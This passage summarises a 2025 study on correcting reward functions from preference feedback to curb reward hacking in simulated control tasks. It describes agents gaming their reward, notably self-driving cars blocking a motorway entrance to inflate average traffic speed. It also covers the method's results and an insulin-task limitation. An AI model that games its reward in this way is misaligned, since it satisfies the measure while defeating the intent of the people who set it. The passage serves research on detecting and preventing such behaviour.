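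*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested a moving reference policy, but on simulated control tasks rather than language models. In one task, self-driving cars earned points for the average speed of traffic, and learned to block a motorway entrance so that no other cars could join. The other tasks involved setting pandemic restrictions, choosing insulin doses and watering tomatoes in a grid.

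Two of the methods compared by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned or corrected a reward function from preferences in each round, then trained a policy with a penalty for departing from a reference. In case a weak fixed reference was holding these methods back, they tried using the previous round's policy instead, but this brought no substantial improvement. The preferences came from the true reward function, not from people, and the reward changed between rounds, so the result doesn't directly test the build-up of hacking in the jargon example.

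Their own method instead compares the trained policy's behaviour with the reference policy's, gets a judgement of which is better, and corrects the reward function if it ranks them differently. The corrections mostly lower the score of the worse behaviour rather than raise the score of the better one. Because the method doesn't penalise the trained policy for departing from the reference, a poor reference doesn't limit how well the policy can perform.

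This method matched or beat the alternatives in all four tasks, and its results were largely unchanged when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. But in the insulin task, performance eventually got worse when a new policy trained on the corrected reward for much longer than the policies used to make the corrections.
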